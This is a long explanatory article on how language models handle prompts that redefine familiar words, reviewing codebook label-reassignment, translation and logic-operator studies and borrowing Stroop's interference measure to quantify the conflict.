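# When a word's familiar meaning conflicts with its stated definition in language models

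## The conflict and how it is measured

A prompt to a large language model can give a familiar word a new meaning. For example, it might include a document whose glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then ask for a word related to "doctor" using only the glossary. The correct answer is "forest". But in nearly all of the model's training text, "doctor" appears near words like "hospital", "patient" and "nurse", and without the glossary "hospital" would be a much more likely answer. Wang (2026) wrote this prompt for *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* to find out how much of the old meaning remains after the word is redefined.

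A word's lexical association is what a model links to it from its ordinary use in training text, such as "hospital" for "doctor". Its explicit definition is the meaning the prompt gives it. In a conflict prompt, the two lead to different answers.

Everyday words are often given definitions that differ from their familiar meanings. Contracts give them technical senses, and software manuals use "thread" in a sense unrelated to sewing. Social scientists face the same problem with codebooks, the written lists of labels and definitions they use to classify texts. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook for news about political events. One of the texts, labeled PROTEST, reports that the Algerian activist Salaheddine Sidhoum went on a 24-hour hunger strike in prison over abuses by the security forces. The researchers then moved the definition of protest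 to the label MOBILIZE, which normally covers troop and police movements, so a model that follows the definitions must now label the hunger strike MOBILIZE.

Models also call tools, which are other programs such as a search engine or a calendar, and choose among them by reading each tool's name and description. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool named `fetch_data`. In the model's training examples, a tool with that name retrieves user records from a database. In the current prompt, the tool gets its data from an outside service instead, so a model that relies on the name may pick a tool that cannot do the job.

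Program code differs slightly because the definition need not be a sentence. What the code does determines what a variable stands for, so a programmer can rename a variable throughout a program without changing how it runs. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, show an example in which GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, summarised a piece of code according to its misleading names rather than what the code did.

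### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To write a reply, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

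The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers in its network that training sets. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. "Doctor" and "hospital" often appear together in that text, so the weights come to encode the association between them.

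A definition in a prompt changes the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes to make a prediction. It does not change the weights, and its influence ends with the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of temporary learning in-context learning. The model learned the word's familiar meaning from a huge quantity of text, whereas the definition is often a single sentence. The familiar meaning does not necessarily prevail, however, because the training text also contains many contracts and textbooks that define a term and then use it as defined.

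After pretraining alone, a language model continues text and often fails to follow instructions in it. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model wrote, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. Instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, corrects much of this. It matters here because applying a glossary is a form of following instructions. Prompts can also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its label. These examples imply a mapping from inputs to labels, which may agree with the written definition or with the label's familiar meaning.

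In tool calls, part of the definition is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of an input or output. Under the Model Context Protocol, a published standard for connecting models to tools, a tool definition includes a name, an optional description and a schema for its inputs. The conflict can also occur within the schema. Lin and colleagues describe a parameter called `timeout`, which a model has learned to fill with a whole number of seconds, in a tool that requires text such as "10s". The model produces the call by predicting tokens, as it does with any other text, so a familiar name can still influence the result.

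### The possible outcomes

Here are the possible responses to two of the conflicts above, with invented replies:

| Outcome | "Doctor" means "forest" | Protest definition moved to MOBILIZE |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the definition | "forest" | MOBILIZE |
| Follows the association | "hospital" | PROTEST |
| Gives another answer | "river" | AID |
| Declines or flags the conflict | Remarks that "doctor" normally means something else | Replies that the label does not fit its definition |

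Studies sort models' answers into slightly different categories. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests models on political texts and sorts their answers into Definition, Original, Other and Invalid, where Invalid means anything outside the list of labels. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) has models translate Mandarin sentences under rules such as one giving the word for "programmer" the meaning "apple", and adds a category for translations that contain both meanings. Neither scheme has a separate category for replies that stop to question the definition. Such replies would normally be counted as Invalid or Other, along with garbled output, so these counts are a poor measure of how often a model detects the conflict.

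The outcome labels describe an answer without grading it. Declining can be the correct response. Lin and colleagues explain that the model should return an empty list when none of the available tools can do what the user wants. Following the definition is not always what the user needs. Wu and colleagues point out that a supplied meaning may be an error, or that both meanings may be valid in different dialects or fields.

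### Why ordinary accuracy cannot tell the outcomes apart

In an unaltered codebook, the label PROTEST appears above a definition of protest. A model can label the news report of the hunger strike PROTEST by applying the definition, by skipping it and matching the report to the word "protest", or by copying the label from a similar example in the prompt, and the answer is scored as correct in each case. He et al. and Mishra et al. both conclude that high accuracy is no evidence that a model applies the codebook it was given.

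Shen and colleagues connect the same difficulty in code to shortcut learning, where a model does well on standard tests by relying on a feature that becomes unreliable when conditions change. Names in code are usually a useful feature. Human programmers rely on them too, and misleading names can give people a false first impression of a program. Because a model can rely on names, a good score on well-named code doesn't prove that it has worked out what the code does.

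To separate the routes, researchers have to make them lead to different answers. Label reassignment does this by attaching each definition in a codebook to a different label without changing the definition's wording. Mishra and colleagues write the labels as ℓ₁ to ℓ_J and the definitions as d₁ to d_J, and choose a permutation π with π(j) ≠ j for every category, so that no definition keeps its original label. If human coders placed a text in category j, a model that follows the reassigned definitions should answer ℓ_π(j), while one that keeps to the original mapping answers ℓ_j.

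A match shows only which mapping the answer agrees with, and Mishra and colleagues note that it does not identify the source of the answer. With eight categories, a blind guess lands on the reassigned label one time in eight. The swap also has to be thorough. He and colleagues left some of the original label names in their instructions and definitions, so they warn that their test does not isolate the effect of familiar meanings.

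A sceptic could object that a codebook that lists protests under MOBILIZE looks like a clerical error, which a sensible reader might correct. Both groups present the swap as a diagnostic and do not claim that anyone would revise a codebook this way. The objection applies less to Wang's glossary prompt, which tells the model to use only the glossary.

### Stroop's colour-word experiment

Psychologists have long had a way to measure how a practised response interferes with a required one. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, printed the words "red", "blue", "green", "brown" and "purple" in coloured ink, each word equally often in the four colours it did not name. One hundred students named the ink colours and ignored the words. They also named the same colours, in the same order, from solid squares. Naming a hundred colours took an average of 63.3 seconds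 with the squares and 110.3 seconds with the words, an increase of 74 percent.

In the reverse task, seventy undergraduates read the words aloud and ignored the ink. They took only 2.3 seconds longer per hundred words when the ink was coloured than when it was black, a difference that Stroop did not consider reliable. He attributed the asymmetry to training, because people have learned one main response to a printed word, reading it, but may respond to a colour by naming it, admiring it or reaching for the coloured object.

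In a third experiment, 32 students practised naming the ink colours for eight days. The interference shrank but did not disappear, and the students became slower at reading words in coloured ink. This new interference faded quickly, with the mean time falling from 34.8 seconds on one day's reading test to 22.0 seconds on the next. Stroop concluded that it is easier to revive old associations than to strengthen new ones that compete with them. MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect*, describes the main findings as highly replicable.

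The squares and the black print are the baselines that make the result interpretable. Without the squares, 110.3 seconds could simply reflect that naming colours is slower than reading. A baseline isolates the part of the delay that the conflicting words cause only if it differs from the critical condition in nothing except the component under test, according to *The loci of Stroop effects*. *The neutral condition in conflict tasks* adds that a neutral stimulus should favour neither response, or both equally.

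A perfectly neutral baseline is hard to find, however. MacLeod describes a 1964 experiment by Klein in which common words with no link to colour, such as "put" and "heart", also slowed people down, and even unpronounceable strings of letters slowed them slightly. So the measured size of the interference depends on the baseline.

Later versions of the task often include a congruent condition, in which the word matches its ink color, such as "blue" printed in blue. *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict* distinguishes interference, in which people respond more slowly to conflicting words than to neutral ones, from facilitation, in which they respond slightly faster to matching words. An ordinary test of a language model resembles a Stroop sheet with only congruent words, where someone could get every item right by reading the words and ignoring the ink.

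### Margin and interference

Wang applies the neutral condition to language models. The conflict prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks about "doctor". The neutral control replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has no strong competing association, such as "class", and changes nothing else. The two answers compared are still "forest" and "hospital". Since "class" has associations of its own, Wang averages over several neutral words for each item.

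Where Stroop used a stopwatch, Wang uses probabilities. The margin is the log-probability of the defined answer minus that of the familiar answer:

margin = ln P("forest") − ln P("hospital")

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so an answer of several tokens is easy to score by adding their log-probabilities. The margin is the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital". A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally probable, and a negative margin means that "hospital" is more probable. At a margin of one nat, "forest" is about 2.7 times as probable as "hospital", and at 2.3 nats it is about ten times as probable.

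Interference is then the drop in the margin that the familiar word causes:

interference = margin in the neutral control − margin in the conflict prompt

The following figures are invented:

| Prompt | P("forest") | P("hospital") | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 0.60 | 0.01 | ln 60 ≈ 4.1 nats |
| Conflict prompt | 0.40 | 0.10 | ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats |

Interference here is about 2.7 nats, so the advantage of "forest" over "hospital" has shrunk by a factor of 15. But "forest" is more likely than "hospital" in both rows, so a test that scored only the preferred answer would show no change. Wang's measurements on the real "doctor" prompt also showed positive interference with "forest" still ahead.

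The two quantities measure different things. If a model had a margin of −1 in both prompts, it would prefer "hospital" each time but show no interference. The familiar word would not explain the error, because the model would have done just as badly with "class". The margin also leaves out every other answer, including "tree", which is a good answer under the glossary. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 therefore give the same margin of 1.4 nats as 0.40 and 0.10, though a model with the smaller probabilities would rarely say either word.

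Wang also asks the model for a word related to "doctor" without redefining "doctor". The prior strength is the log-probability of "hospital" minus that of "forest" after this prompt. It measures how strongly the model favors the familiar answer without a redefinition.

Researchers who have only the text of the replies can instead measure interference as a loss of accuracy relative to a neutral control, such as the placeholder LABEL_1 in a codebook or the name `var0` in code. Replacing good names with placeholders also removes any help the good names gave, so the resulting drop in accuracy shows how much the model relied on them. Only the further drop from placeholders to misleading names is interference.

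### Four views

Researchers' results have led to four views of how models handle a conflict prompt. The first is that a label's familiar meaning is hard to override, so models tend to keep answering by that meaning whatever definition the prompt gives. The second is that capable models follow the stated definition, and failures mostly reflect a lack of size or training. The third is that models weigh the two meanings against each other, and the answer depends on the strength of the familiar association and the support for the definition. The fourth is that the failure lies in binding, the internal link by which a model keeps a word tied to the meaning the prompt gave it.

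## The view that familiar label meanings resist redefinition

The best evidence that familiar meanings are hard to override comes from classification with codebooks, which often define a category differently from the everyday sense of its name. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, but CAMEO, an older scheme for coding political news, excludes them from its protest category. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) uses this example to explain the danger of a model relying on its general idea of a protest. Such a model will give the same answers under both codebooks, so at least one research team will get data on something other than what it defined.

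The two definitions still give the same answer for most real events. Label reassignment creates a much larger conflict, because the definition and the label's familiar meaning give different answers for every text.

### Label reassignment with three labels

Here is an invented codebook with three categories:

| Definition | Original label | Reassigned label |
|---|---|---|
| People gather in public to make a demand | PROTEST | THREATEN |
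| One party gives another material help | AID | PROTEST |
| One party warns another of harm | THREATEN | AID |

The model reads a codebook with reassigned labels and classifies texts that human coders have already labelled using the original codebook. The researcher then compares each answer with the correct label under each codebook.

Suppose the text is "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree", which human coders labelled THREATEN, and the label AID is now paired with the definition of a threat. A model that follows the definitions should answer AID. An answer of THREATEN matches the original label, and PROTEST matches neither mapping. He and colleagues tested a model on this sentence using a larger codebook that also paired the threat definition with AID, and the model answered THREATEN.

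With three labels, there are only two ways to reassign the definitions so that every label gets a new one. With a dozen labels, there are millions. Some reassignments may be easier for a model to follow than others, so a careful test tries several.

### How often models keep the original label

Mishra and colleagues tried ten reassignments on each of three codebooks. The texts were American news reports of protests, short reports of political violence in Pakistan, and single sentences from party manifestos, with 1,000 texts from each collection. The model was Mistral-7B, a small open model with about seven billion weights. These are the average percentages of its answers:

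| Texts | Reassigned definition | Original label | Another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Political violence | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Party manifestos | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

Answers matched the original label more often than the reassigned one in all three collections, by about five to one for protests and nine to one for manifestos. For protests, answers matched the definitions less often than the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing. The gap was much narrower for political violence, where results also varied considerably between reassignments.

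The answers that match neither mapping are evidence against the simplest version of this view, in which Mistral-7B skips the definitions and matches each text to a familiar name. If it had done that, it should have done about as well on the original labels as when it sees only a list of names. With names alone, it scored .441 on political violence, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often the model is right when it uses a label with how many of that label's true cases it finds. With the reassigned codebook, only 20.93 percent of its answers kept the original label. F1 and percentage agreement are different measures, but a gap this wide suggests that the altered definitions did affect the model, mostly by confusing it. The protest results fit the view better, since the model scored .647 with names alone and kept the original label in 55.80 percent of its answers after reassignment.

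Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model ten times the size, gave fewer stray answers but still followed the original labels more often than the definitions. Its answers matched the definitions in 24.5 percent of protest reports and the original labels in 57.0 percent. For political violence the figures were 24.5 and 45.0 percent, and for manifestos they were 0 and 49.5 percent. The test used only 200 texts per collection and one reassignment, so the exact percentages are uncertain. On the same protest reports, the much smaller Llama-3-8B matched the definitions slightly more often, at 28.0 percent.

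### Fine-tuning on the original labels

A common remedy for a model that annotates badly is to fine-tune it, here by training it further on texts that people have already labelled. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three collections and repeated the reassignment test. Both models improved on the ordinary codebooks, but their agreement with the original labels in the reassignment test also rose, by 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points across the six combinations of model and collection. The increase appeared in all 60 comparisons of individual reassignments.

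Agreement with the definitions changed little. It fell by 3 to 4 points on protests for both models, and three of the other changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The only reliable improvement was 1.96 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on manifestos, where the model's agreement with the original labels rose by more than twice as much.

The training setup helps explain this result. Every training text came with its original label, so a model could improve by learning which texts usually get which labels, and it gained nothing by checking whether a definition had changed. Training on many codebooks with changing labels might have a different effect, but this experiment does not test that.

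However, the result affects how to interpret other improvements from fine-tuning. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B with the codebook included in each prompt and raised its F1 on political violence from .53 to .82. That is a large practical gain for anyone who wants more labels like the existing ones, but a researcher who then revises a definition cannot assume that the model's labels will change to match.

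### How much the names contribute

A model could fail with a reassigned codebook because the familiar names interfere, or because it cannot apply the definitions. To distinguish these causes, He and colleagues also tested four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on political news with placeholder labels. With short definitions, the models averaged an F1 of .566 with placeholders and .105 with reassigned names. With a longer codebook that added examples and rules for difficult cases, the scores were .519 and .081. The models could evidently apply the definitions fairly well when the labels had no familiar meaning.

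The drop from .566 to .105 may not measure interference alone, because some of the original label names remained in the prompts. The entry for REQUEST, for example, still contained a rule to use PROTEST for demands made by demonstrating. A model that answered PROTEST could therefore have been following that rule.

The same problem probably affects the political violence results of Mishra and colleagues. They took their codebook from Halterman and Keith. According to its RIOT entry, a clash between students and police belongs under violent political demonstration. Mishra and colleagues moved the labels without rewording the entries, so cross-references like this one would still have pointed to the old names.

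Mishra and colleagues also ran a neutral control in a smaller test that exchanged just two labels per codebook, such as PROTEST and RALLY. Each prompt included demonstrations, chosen for their similarity to the text, that kept the original labels. The reassigned definitions therefore conflicted with both the familiar names and the examples. Replacing the familiar names with neutral ones removed the first conflict. On protests, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 for the reassigned mapping from .221 to .480 and Llama-3.3-70B's from .279 to .454. On political violence, it raised Mistral-7B's F1 only from .370 to .400.

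Names therefore mattered a great deal for protests but very little for political violence. This may be because protest labels such as "rally" and "march" are everyday words that often appear in the reports. For political violence, the demonstrations seem to have been the main obstacle.

### Demonstrations can give a label a new meaning

If the demonstrations were holding the model to the old mapping, changing their labels should help. Mishra and colleagues tested this by varying the definitions and demonstrations separately while keeping the example texts the same. The changed demonstrations resemble the flipped labels that other researchers use to compare small and large models. The table gives Mistral-7B's F1 when every definition moved to a new label, averaged over five reassignments:

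| Texts | Original definitions and demonstrations | Only definitions reassigned | Both reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | .677 | .023 | .497 |
| Political violence | .774 | .025 | .704 |
| Party manifestos | .551 | .021 | .485 |

The last two columns measure agreement with the reassigned mapping. The model almost never used the new labels when the demonstrations kept the old ones, but it recovered most of its original performance when the demonstrations matched the new definitions. Llama-3.3-70B improved in the same way.

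The strongest objection to the claim that familiar meanings resist redefinition is that a model can label protest reports THREATEN after seeing a few examples. The word's ordinary meaning therefore does not fix how the model uses it. When the model fails with a definition alone, the cause must lie at least partly in how the prompt communicates the new meaning.

The reply is limited because the model may have copied labels from the examples without using the definitions. Mishra and colleagues compared the models with a voting rule that finds the labelled texts most similar to the new one and picks their most common label. With the original labels, this rule achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement that demonstrations gave Mistral-7B on manifestos and political violence.

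The voting rule is also a baseline for the reassigned labels. It ignores what labels mean, so renaming them all consistently leaves its scores unchanged, at .649 for protests, .760 for political violence and .515 for manifestos. Mistral-7B scored slightly above the rule with the original labels but below it with the reassigned ones, by about .15 on protests, even though both its definitions and its demonstrations supported the new mapping. The model had adopted the new meaning, but using a familiar word for it still seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat.

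A further comparison shows that definitions can have a strong effect when they agree with the label names. The researchers swapped two labels in the demonstrations and looked at texts that the model would normally have given one of those labels. With only the swapped demonstrations, Llama-3.3-70B switched to the other label in 71 percent of these cases on manifestos and 69 percent on protests. Adding the original codebook cut these rates to 9 and 20 percent. On political violence, it lowered the rate only from 89 to 79 percent. The codebook prompt also gave the model a full list of labels, so the definitions may not account for the whole reduction.

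### Evidence from ordinary codebooks

Reassigned labels are artificial, so it matters whether models also fail to follow definitions in real research codebooks. Halterman and Keith began with simple checks on models of seven to twelve billion parameters. They gave each model a definition copied word for word from the codebook and asked which label it belonged to. Three of the four models did well, so finding a definition in a long prompt was not the main difficulty.

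Applying the definitions was harder. In one test, the researchers added a rule that a category did not apply if the document mentioned an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to some documents. To pass, a model had to reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant were present. The two models tested this way performed poorly. In another experiment, the researchers removed parts of the codebook one at a time. Mistral-7B scored highest with the full codebook, but once most of the other guidance was gone, deleting the definitions and leaving only the labels improved its performance.

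They also read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers. The model labelled one news report RALLY when the word "rally" appeared in its first sentence, although the event met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. The same word-matching produces a correct answer whenever the word in the text is the right label. The model also put a sentence about education funding under welfare, though the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

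Yet definitions do help. On the political news codebook, He and colleagues found that average F1 rose from .457 with label names alone to .574 with short definitions and .633 with the longer guidance. The average weights every category equally, so the gain does not come only from the most common labels. Since the names and definitions agreed, the improvement shows that models use codebook guidance to draw finer distinctions, but not whether they would follow guidance that conflicted with a label's familiar meaning.

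The same models were also surprisingly sensitive to order. Reversing the order of the entries in the longer codebook changed 21.2 percent of their answers, although overall accuracy barely changed, from .619 to .625. When the prompt contained demonstrations but no full definitions, reversing only the list of allowed labels changed 35.4 percent of answers. This instability is a serious problem for researchers who need consistent data, but it is weak evidence that familiar meanings affect the answers, because the label names were the same in both orders.

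Vague codebook definitions may cause some poor results. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, examined errors that Llama-3.3-70B made when classifying political violence and found that the category OTHER was defined as little more than "does not fit elsewhere". They gave it clearer conditions and tightened the neighbouring definition of assassination. On texts they had not used to plan the revision, F1 for OTHER rose from .429 to .535. Replacing the category names with anonymous labels had not helped, so the names were probably not causing these errors.

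People also have trouble with incomplete codebooks. Tai and Li describe a codebook for political credit-claiming whose original coders reached an agreement score of .78 after training and discussion, where 1 is perfect agreement. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about .43. A model that also has only the written definition may fall back on a label's everyday meaning because the definition leaves too much open.

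### Prior ideas about toxicity

Annotation projects often ask whether a message is toxic, but they define toxicity differently. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then used text-comparison software to measure how closely each explanation matched the definitions behind six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of .41 after adjusting for differences in dataset difficulty. Having memorised the texts gave no such advantage.

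Prompting corrected relatively few mistakes. The researchers took the errors that models made when given only the name of the task, then added definitions, examples or automatically improved instructions to the prompts. These additions fixed 34.8 percent of the errors, and only 20.8 percent of those where the model had reported more than 90 percent confidence. Confident errors would be expected to persist if a model's existing idea of toxicity were hard to change.

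Resistance to redefinition need not explain every persistent error. Some of the messages were single words from online games, such as "noob", which neither a person nor a model could reliably judge without context. The correlation also does not show whether a closer match between explanation and definition causes better labelling.

Casanova and colleagues found that definitions could change the models' behaviour. A narrow definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset made the models mark too few messages as toxic, by about 12 percentage points, while a broad definition of toxicity in gaming made them mark about 13 points too many. The models changed their threshold for toxicity to fit the supplied definition even when it was the wrong one for the dataset, and their reported confidence stayed high. Average accuracy with these mismatched definitions still ranged from 76.4 to 82.6 percent,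 compared with 82.0 percent with the right one. The models seem to have kept much of their general idea of toxicity, which the definition made broader or narrower.

### A study whose scoring is unclear

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tried every possible pairing of labels and definitions on several tasks. One task gives a model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The three labels, "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", can be paired with the three definitions in six ways, five of them wrong.

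The researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. GPT-4 scored .83 with the correct pairing of labels and definitions and averaged .74 over the incorrect pairings. Mistral-7B fell from .51 to .48. How to interpret these small drops depends on which answers counted as correct in the swapped runs. The models largely ignored the new definitions if the researchers kept the original labels as the answer key, but largely followed them if the researchers changed the key to match the definitions.

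These readings imply very different scores. GPT-4's test used equal numbers of texts for each label. Suppose GPT-4 had followed the definitions equally well under all six pairings, and the key always contained the original labels. Each of its answers would then match the original label in two of the six pairings, the rate expected by chance, so its average score across all six would be zero. Since it scored .83 for the correct pairing, the other five would have to average −.83/5, or about −.17, which is far below .74.

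Mohammadi and colleagues never state which key they used. They describe one of Llama-3's answers as a misclassification because it followed a swapped definition of "neutral", which suggests that they counted the original labels as correct. But they also report that, in this example, Llama-3 chose the label attached to the neutral definition under all six pairings. If it usually behaved that way, its average with the original key should have been about −.08, but the reported figure is .34. Their conclusions do not settle the question either, since they write in the abstract that models often default to their internal representations, but in the results section that models generally prioritise the explicit definitions.

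The original labels were probably the answer key, and if so, the study strongly supports the view that familiar meanings resist redefinition. But this is too uncertain for the study to count as independent confirmation. In a separate test with false definitions for the same three labels, GPT-4 declined to answer, so it could sometimes recognise a conflict that smaller models overlooked.

### Which models the evidence covers

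That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other evidence comes from smaller models. He and colleagues used models with up to nine billion weights, and Halterman and Keith used models with up to twelve billion. The largest model that Mishra and colleagues tested with reassigned labels was Llama-3.3-70B, released in 2024. Casanova and colleagues included the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but they changed the definition of toxicity rather than swapping labels. None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show whether the strongest current models would still choose PROTEST when the codebook calls for MOBILIZE.

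## The view that capable models follow the stated definition

Most models use the new meaning of a redefined word when they translate a sentence containing it. Wu and colleagues gave new English meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments. Each prompt redefined one noun and asked for an English translation of a short sentence containing it. Nine models produced 54,000 translations in the main experiment. The new meaning alone appeared in 75.07 percent of them and the familiar meaning alone in 19.01 percent. Nearly all the rest contained neither.

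The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) and a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families. DeepSeek-LLM-7B used the new meaning in 24.65 percent of its translations, Gemma-3-27B used it in 97.97 percent, and the other seven used it more than half the time. In every family the larger model used it more often than the smaller one, which is the main reason to connect following definitions with capability.

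### Odd sentences and rare words

In the main experiment, the new meaning always came from a different category, so the rest of the sentence favoured one meaning or the other. For example, if the prompt says that the word for "butterfly" means "red grape", a sentence about students learning the habits of butterflies in biology class makes sense only with the familiar meaning, and one about butterflies being ripe enough to eat only with the new meaning. Models used the new meaning in 64.29 percent of the sentences that suited the familiar meaning and 85.86 percent of those that suited the new one.

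This difference could mean that models adopt a definition mainly to make sense of a sentence that would otherwise be nonsense. Odd sentences affect translation even with no redefinition in the prompt. In that case, the models gave the familiar translation for 85.56 percent of sensible sentences but only 71.00 percent of odd ones.

A second experiment removed this reason by using two meanings from the same category. For example, a sentence about ripe fruit makes sense whether "apple" has its usual meaning or means "red grape". The models still used the new meaning in 79.58 percent of translations. The rate was 77.80 percent among cases where the same model had given the familiar translation when the prompt contained no redefinition. In those cases, the models could evidently translate the familiar meaning but usually followed the new definition.

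Familiar meanings still had some influence. The new meaning appeared in 70.92 percent of translations when the Mandarin word was common and in 78.97 percent when it was rare, as one would expect if common words have stronger associations. However, the word counts came from a Chinese text collection and may not match how often each model saw the words in training.

### Using a definition is different from obeying the prompt

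Wu and colleagues introduced each definition in five ways. The table gives the percentage of translations that used the new meaning:

| How the prompt introduced the definition | Meanings from different categories | Meanings from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| With an instruction to ignore new word rules | 59.70 | 63.39 |
| As a rule in a language game | 71.72 | 77.26 |
| As a fact about a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.52 | 81.96 |
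| As a bare dictionary entry | 81.96 | 87.43 |
| With an instruction to use it even against standard Mandarin | 84.46 | 87.87 |

In the first row, the prompt calls for the familiar translation every time. Seven of the nine models instead used the new meaning in more than half of these cases. Gemma-3-27B did this in about 97 percent of them, so its very high overall rate of using the new meaning partly reflects failures to follow the prompt. A model that followed all five prompts would use the new meaning in 80 percent of its translations, because one of the five calls for the familiar meaning.

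The two exceptions were DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which seldom used the new meaning under any instruction, and GPT-5.5, which used it in 29.08 percent of cases when told to ignore it. Almost all of GPT-5.5's lapses came in sentences that suited the new meaning, where it used that meaning 55.83 percent of the time, compared with 2.33 percent in sentences that suited the familiar one. GPT-5.5 was therefore much more likely to obey the instruction when doing so produced a sensible translation.

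The ignore instruction is slightly ambiguous. It tells the model to ignore "any newly created lexical rule" and then states the definition without calling it a rule, so a model could take the definition as ordinary information about Mandarin. But GPT-5.5 followed the intended reading when the researchers repeated the main experiment with reasoning switched on, which let the model work through intermediate steps before answering. Its use of the new meaning under the ignore instruction fell from 29.08 percent to 0, while its rate in the other four versions was above 99 percent. Its overall rate dropped from 84.32 to 79.77 percent because it followed the ignore instruction better.

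Reasoning had the opposite effect on the two Qwen models, raising Qwen3-8B's overall rate from 56.68 to 98.63 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 88.43 to 99.55 percent. To average that high, Qwen3-8B must have used the new meaning in at least 93 percent of the cases where the prompt told it not to. The models had different reasoning systems and output length limits, so the experiment cannot show why reasoning affected them differently.

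GPT-5.5 with reasoning provides the strongest evidence that capable models follow stated definitions, because it used a definition when the prompt called for it and ignored it otherwise. The Qwen results support the narrower claim that a definition in the prompt can easily displace a familiar meaning. Wu and colleagues therefore advise translators to delete a glossary entry they know is wrong for their text rather than rely on the model to ignore it.

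### Tentative wording, repetition and position

Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered the use of the new meaning from 75.07 to 57.34 percent, and it fell in all nine models. The fall was much larger in sentences that suited the familiar meaning (64.29 to 39.41 percent) than in those that suited the new one (85.86 to 75.28 percent). This is sensible, because a reader whose dictionary gives only a possible meaning has to use the sentence to decide whether it applies.

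Repeating the definition had little overall effect. When the researchers placed one copy between the instruction and the sentence, the models used the new meaning in 75.07 percent of translations. The figure was 75.48 percent with two copies in a row, 73.23 percent with three and 71.65 percent with five. In one condition, which combined the language-game wording with sentences that suited the familiar meaning, five copies reduced GPT-5.5's use of the new meaning from 93.67 to 30.83 percent.

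Putting one copy before the instruction and another after the sentence worked better, with an overall rate of 86.56 percent. A single copy in either place did about as well as one in the middle, so the advantage came from having a definition at both ends of the prompt.

The same arrangement raised use of the new meaning under the ignore instruction to 77.83 percent, from 61.94 percent with two adjacent copies. However, only the first copy carried the instruction. The second was a bare definition at the end of the prompt, which a model might reasonably treat as a new statement. The layout may also account for some of the effect, because separate copies had their own lines while adjacent copies shared one.

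### Redefined logic operators

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *When Models Ignore Definitions*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on questions about logic and digital circuits, and reported that the models systematically tended to fall back on the standard meanings of redefined operators. On the questions that tested this, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7 percent and Gemini scored 71.4 percent.

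Those percentages correspond to six, six and five correct answers out of seven, so the models applied the new definition in 17 of 21 cases. The claim of a systematic failure rests on the other four answers, and the whole test has only 30 questions. The paper's list of failures also shows eight wrong answers for Gemini, although its overall score of 80 percent implies six. The results are useful as examples, but they cannot establish how often such failures occur.

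One clear failure involved Boolean algebra, which works with true and false values. Normally, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The question redefined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition, this becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. Under the standard meaning, it simplifies to B. Claude applied the new definition, but ChatGPT and Gemini answered B.

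Another question is harder to judge. It stated that a NAND gate, a circuit component, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. That describes an AND gate, whereas a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. ChatGPT accepted the statement, while Claude rejected it and used the standard behaviour. Thota and colleagues counted Claude's answer as wrong but noted that this depends on a scoring rule that gives the prompt's definitions priority.

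### Stipulation or evidence

Whether Claude made a mistake depends on whether the NAND sentence was a stipulation or a claim about how NAND gates work. A stipulation sets the meaning of a word for a particular text, as when a contract says that "the Property" includes the garage, so it can be confusing or inconvenient but not false. If the sentence was a claim about how the gates work, a reader who knows about circuits has good reason to doubt it.

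The argument for following a stated definition is that the author of an exam or a specification is entitled to decide what its terms mean. A reader who silently reverts to the usual meaning answers a different question from the one asked. The reader may also be unable to see why the author chose an unusual definition. A research codebook, for example, may define a word specifically to depart from everyday usage.

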